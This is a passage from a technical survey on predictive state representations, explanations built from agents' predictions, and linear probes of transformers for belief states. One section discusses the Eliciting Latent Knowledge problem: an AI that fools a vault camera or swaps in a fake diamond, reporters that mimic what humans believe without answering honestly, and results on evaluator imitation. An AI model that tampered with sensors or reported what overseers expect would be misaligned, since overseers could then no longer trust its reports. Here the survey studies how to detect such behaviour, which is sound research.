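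Neither agent made a significant difference to the points scored. When the wind came at regular intervals, the participant spent less time in it with either agent than with none. One agent gave useful warnings after two gusts, while the other needed six or seven but eventually predicted more accurately. With the faster agent, the participant usually waited for the warning before moving, and wrote "With trust in my agent, I can let [my] mind wander". With the slower one, the participant often relied on counting and used the vibration only to check the count.

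Both agents were answering the same question, and the participant knew in detail how such agents work. The difference in behaviour seems to have come from how soon each agent proved useful, although Brenneis and colleagues say that a single expert participant isn't enough to establish this. Parker's *Learning to Partner* (2024) extends this work with a study of simulated prosthesis use that compares direct with predictive feedback, using interviews and measurements of eye and hand movements.

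In the arm and virtual reality experiments, people felt a vibration or heard a sound based on a prediction that a designer had chosen for the task. They didn't have to read a state. The results give some reason to think that one well-chosen, timely prediction can help a person coordinate with a machine. They don't show that a person could make sense of hundreds of predictions, or use them to work out why a machine acted as it did.

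### Action values made from named predictions

A person can find out what an agent does with its predictions if the agent has nothing else to base its choices on. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, built such an agent. For each possible action, a neural network predicts several quantities that people can understand, such as how much a spacecraft's speed will change or whether it will land safely. A second network combines those predictions into a value for the action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value:

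$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{C}\big(\hat{Q}_F(s,a)\big)$$

*Q̂_F* is the list of predictions and *Ĉ* is the combining network. The predictions are GVFs about what will happen if the agent takes action *a* and then follows its own policy, which is why Lin and colleagues call the design an embedded self-prediction (ESP) model. Errors in the estimated reward train only the combining network. The prediction network learns only from its own targets, so reward training can't directly make a prediction depart from its stated meaning.

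This makes it possible to explain why the agent prefers action *a* to action *b*. The difference in value divides exactly into one contribution for each prediction:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,b) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\big(\hat{Q}_{F,i}(s,a) - \hat{Q}_{F,i}(s,b)\big)$$

Each weight *θᵢ* is the average effect of a small change in prediction *i* as all the predictions move in a straight line from their values for *b* to their values for *a*. To shorten the explanation, Lin and colleagues keep only the smallest set of favourable contributions that outweighs all the unfavourable ones. For example, if the contributions were +5, +3, +1 and −4, they would keep only the +5.

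Here, an explanation counts as sound if its contributions add up to the difference in value. This rules out explanations unrelated to the agent's calculation, but it is a weak condition when the combining network is nonlinear, because many sets of weights give the same total, and the straight-line rule picks one of them.

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) describes an earlier method that starts from a person's question, such as why the agent went up and then right instead of right and then up. The method builds a second policy that follows the person's suggestion and compares its consequences with those of the agent's own policy. People can therefore ask about whole courses of action. But Lin and colleagues object that the explanations aren't tied to how the agent actually chose, and that the method needs simulations, which may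 be impractical or impossible to run.

Over ten runs, the ESP agents ended up statistically indistinguishable from ordinary DQN agents in Lunar Lander and in Cart Pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. The hardest of the three games was Tug of War, a two-player strategy game built in StarCraft 2, with thousands of possible actions. An ESP agent with 17 predictions learned to win almost every game against the opponent it trained against. A DQN agent with the same 17-number bottleneck, but no targets for those numbers, consistently failed to learn. Giving the numbers a meaning seems to have made them easier to train, as with the GVF networks of Schlegel and colleagues.

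Lin and colleagues also checked the predictions by simulating the agent's behavior from a set of test situations. The prediction errors were small by the end of training in all three games.

Some of the explanations exposed mistakes. One Cart Pole agent correctly pushed left when the cart was near the right-hand edge, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirror-image situation, near the left-hand edge, it should have pushed right but pushed left again. The explanation showed that the pole's angle had influenced this choice more than the danger of going over the edge, and Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent needed more training on that side.

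In Tug of War, an agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent because it hardly defended its lower base against a large attack, although it had enough money for a stronger defence. Its predictions showed that a stronger defence would work, but the combining network gave more weight to the damage the agent expected to do later in the upper lane. Lin and colleagues traced the error to the agent's training opponent, which had probably never beaten it with such an attack.

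These explanations answer more of a person's questions than a predictive state does, but they leave out how the first network arrived at its predictions. They also depend on what the designer chooses to have the agent predict. An agent that predicted only its future reward could learn to play well, but its explanation for every choice would be that it expected more reward. Lin and colleagues selected and interpreted the examples themselves, and left it to later user studies to test whether such explanations help other people spot an agent's flaws.

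## When the reading misleads, and how to check it

A person can know exactly what an agent is predicting and still be misled by the prediction. Lin and colleagues could compare their agent's predictions with simulated outcomes, but people who work with an agent in the real world often have no simulator. They need other checks, and the right one depends on what has gone wrong.

### Tracking instead of predicting

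Some learned predictions follow a signal's current value instead of anticipating it, as one of the two elbow-angle predictions did for the robotic arm. Ordinary error measures can favour such a prediction, as *What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) shows with a signal that switches between 0 and 1. The discount is 0.3, so only the next few steps matter. One hypothetical prediction repeats the latest reading. The other is never quite right, but it rises and falls ahead of the signal. The first prediction has the lower total error.

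For example, suppose the signal is off for 20 steps and then on for 20, with the correct answers scaled between 0 and 1. Repeating the latest reading gives nearly the right answer most of the time, because the near future is usually the same as the present. The error is 1 just before each switch, 0.3 one step earlier, 0.09 one step before that, and so on, for a total of about 2.9 over the 40 steps. A prediction that anticipates both switches but is off by 0.1 at every step has a total error of 4. Squaring the errors before adding them reverses the ranking, to about 2.2 against 0.4, so the misleading result is partly due to the choice of error measure. An agent that wants to avoid collisions needs the second prediction, because the first gives no warning until the collision has happened.

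Kearney and colleagues then tried a version of Ring's layered predictions in the video game Minecraft. The agent moved around a square pen, 30 blocks on each side. Each wall had a different coloured base and a silver column in the middle. At each step the agent received 100 randomly chosen pixels from a camera image and one bit showing whether it was touching anything. The experimenters used only Ring's first two layers. The first layer was a touch prediction, which predicted what the agent would feel if it reached out. The second layer, touch-left and touch-right, predicted what the touch prediction would be after a turn in either direction.

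They built this set of three predictions twice. The touch predictions in the two versions had the same signal, policy and discount, and differed only in their inputs. One used tile coding, which divides the range of the inputs into overlapping regions and gives each region its own weight. The other had a single input that was always 1, and so only one weight. This constant input couldn't show whether there was a wall ahead, but the agent kept adjusting the weight as it learned, so the prediction went up when the agent touched a wall and indicated a wall only then.

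The agent's behaviour didn't always match the behaviour in the question, so Kearney and colleagues couldn't just compare each prediction with what happened next. They used RUPEE (recent unsigned projected error estimate), which an agent can compute as it learns. Roughly, it estimates how far a prediction still is from the best that its own inputs allow. Over 250,000 steps, averaged across 30 trials, the touch prediction with the constant input accumulated less of this error than the tile-coded one. A prediction with one constant input has very little room to improve. RUPEE can therefore show that a prediction has nearly finished learning, but it is a poor way to choose between predictions with different inputs.

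The problem appeared in the second layer, in the touch-left and touch-right predictions. Both versions gave these predictions adequate inputs (the pixels, the touch bit and the touch prediction), and only their targets differed. Their measured errors grew at about the same rate and were only slightly higher in the version built on the constant input. Kearney and colleagues then averaged the predictions over 150 occasions when the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, leaving the wall on its right. In the version built on the constant input, touch-right rose while the wall was still straight ahead, and touch-left indicated a wall on the left even as the agent turned away from the wall. The predictions built on the tile-coded version were much closer to the truth.

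The cause is the second layer's learning target. If the touch prediction only reflects recent contact, its value after a left turn depends on whether the agent has just bumped into something. Better inputs to touch-left can't fix that. Someone who read only the definitions would have given both versions of touch-left the same label.

### Checking the inputs

Kearney and colleagues propose using step sizes, also called learning rates, to check whether a prediction's inputs are relevant to its question. They extended an existing method that gives every weight its own step size. The method raises the step size when successive corrections push the weight in the same direction and lowers it when they overshoot, so a weight that has settled ends up with a small step size.

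Step sizes alone gave only half the answer. For touch-left and touch-right, they shrank in the good version and stayed at about 0.25 in the bad one. But for the two touch predictions themselves, they ended up much the same. Kearney and colleagues therefore divided the size of each weight by its step size:

$$\text{relevance}_i = \frac{|w_i|}{\alpha_i}$$

Relevance is high for an input that has a large weight and has settled. The constant input also settled, but its weight stayed small, so its relevance was low. The measure separated the good version from the bad one in both layers, and an agent can calculate it without knowing the true answers.

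The idea is promising but has little support. Kearney and colleagues added the weights after step sizes alone had failed, and tested the revised measure on the same pair of networks, one of which they had deliberately handicapped. The measure also depends on units, since doubling the scale of an input halves the weight it needs. More seriously, it doesn't test for anticipation. If the handicapped prediction had used the touch bit as its input, that input would probably have received a large, settled weight, because the agent can feel a surface it is already touching, so the relevance would be high even though the prediction gave no warning of contact.

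A more direct check is to score the touch prediction only when the agent isn't touching anything and then reaches out. A prediction that only tracks whether the agent is touching something now will be wrong in front of every wall. This check works only if the agent reaches out often enough and someone realizes which moments matter. Kearney and colleagues concede that their comparison relied on inspection by designers, who could work out the right answers because the room was so simple. Looking inside the learning process may still help detect other faults. Kearney and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes in step sizes revealed physical damage to a robot.

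### When does a prediction count as knowledge?

Kearney and Pilarski relate the problem of tracking to epistemology, the study of knowledge. On a traditional account, you know something if you believe it, it is true, and you have a justification for it. They set belief aside and ask what truth and justification would be for a GVF. A prediction is true to the extent that it matches what the agent later observes. It might seem justified if it is reliable, meaning usually accurate.

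Kearney and Pilarski doubt that reliability is enough, and use an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A driver passes through a district full of fake barns, which look real from the road. He happens to look at the one real barn and thinks "that's a barn". He is right only by luck, since a few metres further on he would have been wrong. Similarly, a general value function that outputs random numbers can be exactly right at one step. To rule out luck we have to look at more steps, but it isn't clear which ones. An agent in the real world can't check every possible state, and they argue that nothing in the world makes one set of states the right one to check.

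This is a problem for an agent that has to assess itself. A touch prediction learned from camera images in a room with solid walls could have an excellent record and still fail in front of a life-sized photograph of a wall. The record would not reveal this weakness, because the agent has never seen such a photograph.

The argument is weaker when a person assesses the predictions, because the person's purpose determines which states matter. Someone who relies on the office robot to find its charger cares about its predictions at the junctions near the charger, and can check those. The elbow example shows that average accuracy over a whole trial is the wrong measure, not that knowledge needs something beyond accuracy. Measuring accuracy when the arm starts or stops moving would have exposed the prediction that tracked. Kearney and Pilarski suggested using internal signals about learning as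 a further source of justification, and the Minecraft work was a first attempt at this.

### The same wall

A prediction can also be accurate without capturing the concept a person reads into it. Kearney and Oxton argue this from the work of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that meaning involves three things. They call these sensation, perception and generality. Suppose you are camping and notice smoke. The smoke by itself is a sensation. Linking it to fire is perception, which can be automatic. But the fire might be a campfire, which means there are people in the forest, or lightning might have started it. You decide through generality, by applying a general idea, such as "campfire", to this particular smoke, perhaps because there isn't much of it.

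Kearney and Oxton find sensation and perception in a GVF. Sensation is the raw observations, and perception is the learned estimate, which relates observations and actions to a signal. They find no generality, because the estimate averages over everything that has happened in similar situations and keeps no record of separate occasions. They think this is why an agent with only GVFs can't recognize a wall it has bumped into before.

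To fix this, they build a model out of many predictions, so that the agent can compare contexts. They think the difficulty lies in how researchers organize predictions, not in how agents learn them.

The argument works against a single GVF, and against a large collection of unrelated GVFs like Horde's. It is much weaker against a PSR, whose update rule already relates its predictions to one another. If two walls differ in anything the agent could find out, such as the colour of the base, some test gives different results for them, and the predictive state can distinguish them.

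There is also evidence that predictions can express general ideas. In *Grounding Abstractions in Predictive State Representations*, Tanner and colleagues (2007) report that a state built around a single one-bit sensor could represent "back against a wall", "in a corner" and "in a room". In *Relational Knowledge with Predictive State Representations*, Wingate, Soni and colleagues (2007) used the wildcard tests that Koop describes to capture relations between blocks, so an agent could use one policy across different tasks and ignore irrelevant properties of the blocks. A relation that holds for any pair of blocks seems to be the kind of generality Kearney and Oxton have in mind. But it doesn't answer their example about the wall, because the agent's eye identified each block by number.

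The example holds in one case. Suppose a robot is in a square room with four identical walls. It could bump into one wall, back off and bump into it again, or it could turn round after the first bump, cross the room and bump into the opposite wall. Every test has the same probability after either history, so the robot's predictive state is the same and doesn't indicate whether this is the wall it hit before. Kearney and Oxton's remedy wouldn't help, because a model made of predictions can't distinguish two histories if all the predictions agree. If the robot could leave a chalk mark on the first wall, the two histories would lead to different predictions.

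The question "is this the same wall?" is about the past, and the simplest way to answer it is to keep a log of what the robot did.

### The diamond and the camera

People usually want to know about things in the world, while tests refer only to actions and sensor readings. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a case where this difference matters a great deal. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One learned model predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another learns to imitate people's judgements of such videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose predicted video people would like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there, and the predicted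 video would look just as good as if the diamond were safe.

Christiano and colleagues accept that extra cameras might help. But they think it would be dangerous to depend on more and more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system, because a capable enough AI might find a way round any set of them. They would rather extract the information the model already has. If the model can predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with the camera, something inside the model must reflect the tampering.

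A small example shows what a predictive state would contain. Suppose the AI can also lower the diamond's pedestal and weigh whatever is on it. The possibilities form a small outcome matrix:

| Situation | Wait, and see the diamond | Lower the pedestal, and see the diamond go down | Weigh the stone, and read the right weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, camera working | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond gone, camera showing a recording | 1 | 0 | 0 |
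| Fake of the same weight, camera working | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone watching the screen can't tell the first two situations apart, but a sufficient predictive state must distinguish them, because two of the tests have different results. Such a state encodes every difference that some available test would reveal, but it doesn't indicate which test answers "is the diamond still there?" A person can pick out the second column because they know how pedestals and cameras work. They might not be able to find the right column among thousands, or if the tampering relied on physics that nobody understands.

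The first and third rows are identical, so the AI's state is the same for a real diamond and a good fake. A jeweller could tell them apart, but the AI has no test that would. The load in Baisero and Amato's delivery task was missing from the agent's state for the same reason.

A person can check for a fake video by asking for predictions about actions that should change the picture. If the predicted picture stays the same, the video may be fake. This check would fail if the fake video responded realistically to everything the AI could do, and someone would then have to open the vault and look.

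A belief state would do better only if its designer had thought to include hidden states for "diamond gone, camera showing a recording" and "fake diamond". It would then give the probability of each directly. Otherwise, it would probably show the diamond as safe.

### Training a translator

One way to avoid choosing tests by hand is to train a second system to answer questions in ordinary language from the predictor's internal state. Christiano and colleagues call this system the reporter. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter has to learn from easy cases and generalize to hard ones.

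They describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" infers what happened from the predictor's state and puts it into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every position in space, the direct translator finds the position containing the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. A "human simulator" infers what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so training data from those cases can't distinguish them. When the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator fits it better because it reproduces them.

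A predictive state doesn't remove this difficulty and might make it slightly worse, because the state consists of predicted observations, which are all the human simulator needs.

Better training data may not solve the problem either. One proposal has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong, but one that imitated an observer who checked for every trick a person might think of would get them right. The second reporter would still miss a trick based on something no person knows. In the report's example, the AI uses an obscure fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory.

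Christiano and colleagues also consider having people adopt the AI's own model of the world, but the best model for prediction may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A predictive state has this mismatch from the start, since by design none of its entries is about a diamond.

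### Replies up to 2026

*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, discusses a proposal to favour reporters whose answers vary more, and gives the counterexample of a reporter that varies its answers at random. Rewarding variety might seem to favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator answers "yes, the diamond is there" whenever the video looks right, while the translator sometimes answers "no" to the same video.

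A network can hold correct information that its outputs don't reflect. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes experiments by Mallen and colleagues, who trained language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Simple classifiers applied to the middle layers could often still recover the right answer. But the experimenters had planted the errors and knew the right answers, unlike someone who can't tell whether a diamond is real.

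Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the problem mathematically. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. A variable is latent for a person who can't observe it directly, so the training signal can't depend on it directly. Their example is an agent that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. People who haven't measured sunshine can't reward the agent for getting it right.

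They prove two main results about agents that perform optimally under the training signal. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every such agent imitates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that imitates the evaluator.

The title makes a stronger claim than the second theorem supports. The theorem applies to training methods that don't favour one agent over another when both do equally well in training. Such a method can't guarantee an honest agent, though it may still produce one. The theorem doesn't cover methods that look inside the agent or favour honest agents for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, but they don't offer a solution. They also assume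 that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This leaves out the hardest part of interpreting a predictive state, which is first working out what "diamond" corresponds to.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites recent evidence that the gap between what models represent and what they output is "empirical rather than purely theoretical". The method trains a language model with evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is. After training, people ask the model to answer as if the evaluator were ideal. The model might learn what better evaluators have in common and extend it correctly to the ideal one, or it might learn to imitate the best evaluator used in training. Both would fit the training data equally well. Friedl and colleagues' second theorem is about this kind of ambiguity.

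### Tests the agent has never run

An agent could check any grounded prediction against experience, but often it hasn't yet done so. It can give a probability for a test it has never tried, and the number looks the same as one based on a thousand trials.

An extreme example is an agent in the float/reset system that has only ever floated. Every observation it has received was 0, so a model in which the sensor always reads 0 fits its experience perfectly. That model assigns probability 0 to observing 1 on a reset, but the true probability is 1 straight after a reset and never falls below 0.2, however long the agent floats. The agent cannot discover this error by floating more.

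Real cases are less extreme but harder to notice. Kearney and colleagues point out that designers often calculate a prediction's error from a stored stretch of recent experience, which covers only the situations the agent happened to visit. This ignores errors in other situations. Off-policy learning doesn't remove the problem, because the agent still learns nothing about actions it never takes.

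The most useful safeguard is to show how much relevant experience each prediction is based on. For a simple test, this could be the number of times the agent has carried it out from similar situations. For a GVF, it could be the number of steps on which the agent's behaviour matched the policy in the question. A person would treat "0.9, never tried" differently from "0.9, tried 400 times". Someone still has to judge which situations count as similar, which raises Kearney and Pilarski's question about which states to check.

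The agent can also run the test, but that may take many trials. In the earlier calculation of the agent's position, a prediction of 0.70 instead of 0.6875 gave one of the cells a negative probability. The agent would need more than 5,000 trials, all starting from the same predictive state, to tell those two values apart with 95% confidence by counting.

Some tests are too risky to run, such as an office robot checking its prediction about rolling off the top of the stairs. Other tests change what they measure. For example, if someone takes a diamond out of a vault to examine it, it is no longer in the vault. A designer can run dangerous tests in a simulator, but then the results depend on the simulator being right, and the designer is again responsible for correcting mistakes.

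### Too many predictions to read

A complete predictive state can also be correct, well tested and far too large for anyone to read. A linear PSR for the ten-bit register needs 1,024 core tests. Once the agent has seen every bit, one of the ten-step tests that check the whole register has a prediction of 1, and the other 1,023 have predictions of 0. Rivest and Schapire's robot stores the same information as 20 true-or-false values, which a person can read. A different choice of predictions can therefore make the same knowledge much easier to understand.

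A predictive state representation (PSR) is harder to read correctly when the system has a camera. *Approximate Predictive State Representations* (Wolfe, James and Singh, 2008) says that learning exact PSRs can't scale to complex systems, and takes first steps towards a theory of approximate ones. An approximate model may be small enough to learn, but a person reading it also has to know how large its errors are for the question they care about.

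*Abstraction in Predictive State Representations* (Soni and Singh, 2007) gives a method for turning a PSR into a smaller one that answers only the abstract questions a person chooses. For example, someone may want to know whether an object is in an image and not care about individual pixels. The smaller model answers the chosen questions exactly, so its answers are as accurate as the original's. A person can check this by putting the same questions to both models.

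The choice of questions then determines what the person can find out. Suppose the vault's owner asks only whether the camera will show a diamond if the AI leaves everything alone. The smaller model then keeps only the first column in the table of three situations. It correctly predicts 1 in every row, but no longer contains any sign that the diamond has gone.

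## Looking for predictive states in ordinary trained networks

A network trained to predict may learn a predictive state even if its design doesn't require one, because accurate prediction requires a good summary of the past. To check, researchers train an ordinary network, work out what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of, and look for those quantities in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Most of this work uses streams of symbols without actions, so a test is a sequence of future symbols.

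### A triangle of belief states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of a hidden Markov model called Mess3. Mess3 has three hidden states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At each step, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of the resulting state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

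An observer who knows these numbers can keep a belief state. It starts at (0.333, 0.333, 0.333). After an A it is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and after an A then a B it is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Since the three probabilities add up to one, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

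The transformer had four layers and read up to ten letters at a time. It learned only to predict the next letter and never saw the hidden states. At each position in the sequence, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. Here the vector had 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for a single matrix *W* and vector *c* that would turn the final vector *a* into the correct belief state *b* for every sequence:

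$$b \approx W a + c$$

Researchers call such a regression a linear probe. The resulting points closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression with 64 inputs might produce almost any shape, so Shai and colleagues ran controls. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle. When they fitted it to 20% of the data, it worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal also appeared gradually during training, as the transformer's predictions improved.

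The same probe would also reveal a predictive state, because multiplying a belief state *b* by the outcome matrix *U* gives the predictions for the core tests. Anyone who can recover *b* from the activations with a linear map can therefore also recover the probability of any future sequence. In effect, Shai and colleagues found a transformed PSR and chose the matrix that translates it into hidden states. As in the four-cell corridor, people supplied the names of those states, which were not in the data.

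### Why a next-symbol predictor needs a longer view

A network that only has to predict the next symbol still needs more than the probabilities for that symbol. Shai and colleagues explain why, using a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit.

After the symbols 01, an observer knows that the random bit comes next. After 10, the observer can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of the pattern. After either pair, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the sequence 010 must be followed by 0, and 100 by 1. A recurrent network that gave 01 and 10 the same state because they lead to the same next-symbol prediction would get the symbol after that 0 wrong half the time.

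The argument is weaker for transformers, which can look back at earlier symbols. Experiments on Mess3 can't settle the question, because the probabilities of its three possible next symbols are enough to calculate the belief state. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process called RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. RRXOR has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next symbol.

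They measured the distances between the transformer's representations of different histories. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between next-symbol probabilities explained only 31%. The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that mattered only for predicting symbols after the next one.

But for RRXOR, the probe failed on each layer alone and worked only on all the layers together. The final layer doesn't have to preserve distinctions that don't affect the next symbol. Combining the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, so the shuffling control that Shai and colleagues describe for Mess3 would have been even more useful here.

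A failed probe doesn't show that a network lacks the state either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly but doesn't represent the belief states linearly.

### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

A probe shows that the information is present, but not how the network computes it. Bayesian updating revises the belief state after each symbol in turn, whereas a transformer layer handles all positions at once. Its attention heads add up contributions from earlier positions, each multiplied by a weight that can't be negative.

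In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out how a single attention layer could approximate the rule. It could treat each past symbol as separate evidence about the current hidden state *S* and add up the effects:

$$P(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[P(S_d \mid z_s) - P(S_d)\big]$$

Here *d* is the current position, and *z_s* is the symbol at position *s*. Suppose Mess3 stays in its state with probability 0.7 and emits that state's letter with probability 0.6. A single A changes the belief state from equal thirds to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a shift of (+0.267, −0.133, −0.133). One step later, the shift shrinks to 0.55 of its original size. After an A and then a B, adding A's reduced shift and B's full shift to equal thirds gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), while Bayes' rule gives (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

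Piotrowski and colleagues found both patterns in one-layer transformers. After attention, the activations formed the fractal that the approximation predicts. The layer's small feedforward network, which processes each position separately, then transformed this into the fractal for exact belief states. The attention weights fell by a factor of about 0.55 with each step back, as the theory predicts. The activations after attention matched the prediction most closely when each state emitted its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6.

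The theory also predicted that a single attention head would not be enough when the process usually leaves its current state. In that case, an A is evidence for the first hidden state now, against it at the next step, and for it again at the step after that. Its contributions must therefore alternate in sign, which a single head can't produce. Transformers with one head did form an incomplete pattern and predict less well. With two heads, one provided the positive contributions and the other the negative ones. This is better evidence than a good probe fit, because the theory predicted what the network could and couldn't do. But Piotrowski and colleagues tested it only on Mess3 and small transformers.

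### States that are not distributions over hidden states

Some processes, such as Jaeger's probability clock, have a small predictive state but no equivalent model with a finite number of hidden states. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on two such processes.

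One of them, Bloch Walk, emits the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its equations come from quantum theory, but both the data and the networks are ordinary. Its state consists of two numbers, *x* and *z*, which give the position of a point in a disc. With the settings in the experiment, the equations give these probabilities for the next symbol:

$$P(0),\,P(1) = 0.25 \pm 0.069\,z \qquad P(2),\,P(3) = 0.25 \pm 0.069\,x$$

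At the start both numbers are zero. After a 2, another 2 has probability 0.269 and a 3 has probability 0.231. If a 0 follows, the two probabilities almost swap, to 0.232 and 0.268. No finite set of hidden states can reproduce this behaviour exactly, but a linear PSR can, with "the next symbol is 0", "the next symbol is 1" and "the next symbol is 2" as its core tests.

A linear probe recovered the disc from the trained networks but not from untrained ones. Riechers and colleagues then compared the angles between pairs of states in the networks with those in the theory, and they matched almost perfectly (*R²* of at least 0.99). For a hidden-state model that remembers only the last three symbols, *R²* was between 0.42 and 0.56. They got similar results for the other process, Moon, which no finite quantum system can generate either. Moon has a three-dimensional model of the same general kind.

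The Bloch Walk result is less surprising than the quantum terminology suggests. The network predicts the next symbol by computing a logit for each possible symbol. The difference between the logits for 0 and 1 is almost exactly proportional to *z*, and the difference between those for 2 and 3 is almost exactly proportional to *x*. Any network that predicts well must therefore represent *x* and *z* nearly linearly just before its output. The three-symbol model was also a weak comparison. Still, the experiment shows that searching these networks for probabilities of hidden states would be looking for the wrong thing.

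### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The networks in those experiments only made predictions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that act. If an agent can achieve enough different goals, we can work out the probabilities of its actions' outcomes from its choices, without looking inside the agent.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the state in full and chooses its actions deterministically. For every goal made up of at most *n* steps in sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. If *P* is the true probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, the agent's policy then determines an estimate *P̂* with

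$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and about 0.02 for goals of 1,000 steps. Because the agent observes the full state, *P* is the prediction for a one-step test.

In this procedure, a researcher offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the researcher wants to know how likely a push is to open a stiff door. The robot's goal is to push the door on 100 separate occasions, and its first action commits it to aiming for either at most *k* openings or more than *k*. If the true probability is 0.3, a perfect agent will aim for "more than *k*" while *k* is below 30, and switch at 30. The researcher subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by 100, which gives 0.295. Varying *k* lets the researcher estimate the probability, which a single even bet, as in *What Capable Agents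 Must Know*, generally can't do.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can perform perfectly on one-step goals without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. For example, if every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal.

They tested a simplified procedure on agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 with the least experience and ten-step goals to 0.031 with the most experience and 600-step goals. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

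However, these agents already had explicit models, learned from experience and used for planning. After 10,000 steps, an agent had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, so chance alone would make its own model wrong by roughly 0.03. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered almost everything the agents had learned. The experiment doesn't test the theorem's more surprising claim, that agents trained without a model must also have one. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model, for example to plan.

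Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn when it can't see the whole state, which is the case PSRs are for. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their claim to that case.

### Good predictions from an incoherent state

A network can predict well without a consistent state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it keeps no record of the board.

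Vafa and colleagues therefore check longer sequences of moves against two requirements. Compression requires the network to allow the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state. Distinction requires it to allow some continuation after one history but not the other when the two lead to different states. A predictive state must also meet both requirements.

They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Some learned from the shortest routes, some from slightly altered versions of these, and some from random walks. The table gives the results as fractions, where 1 is perfect. Compression is how often the network treated two histories alike when it should have. Distinction is the share of the true differences between states that it reproduced.

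| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A linear probe found the car's position in all three networks, so a successful probe doesn't show that a network will treat two routes to the same place alike. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets.

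These faults mattered when the route changed. The network trained on shortest routes normally gave a valid route 99% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of its turns with the legal turn it had given the lowest probability. It succeeded 66% of the time when 1% of turns were replaced, and 6% of the time when 10% were replaced. The random-walk network still succeeded about half the time with 75% of turns replaced.

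The training data may explain part of the low distinction scores, because a network trained only on shortest routes never sees legal turns that no shortest route takes. The compression failures are harder to explain this way. Mess3 can produce any sequence of letters, so Shai and colleagues' transformer had much more varied training data. The taxi results don't contradict Richens and colleagues' theorem, which applies only to agents that can achieve many different goals.

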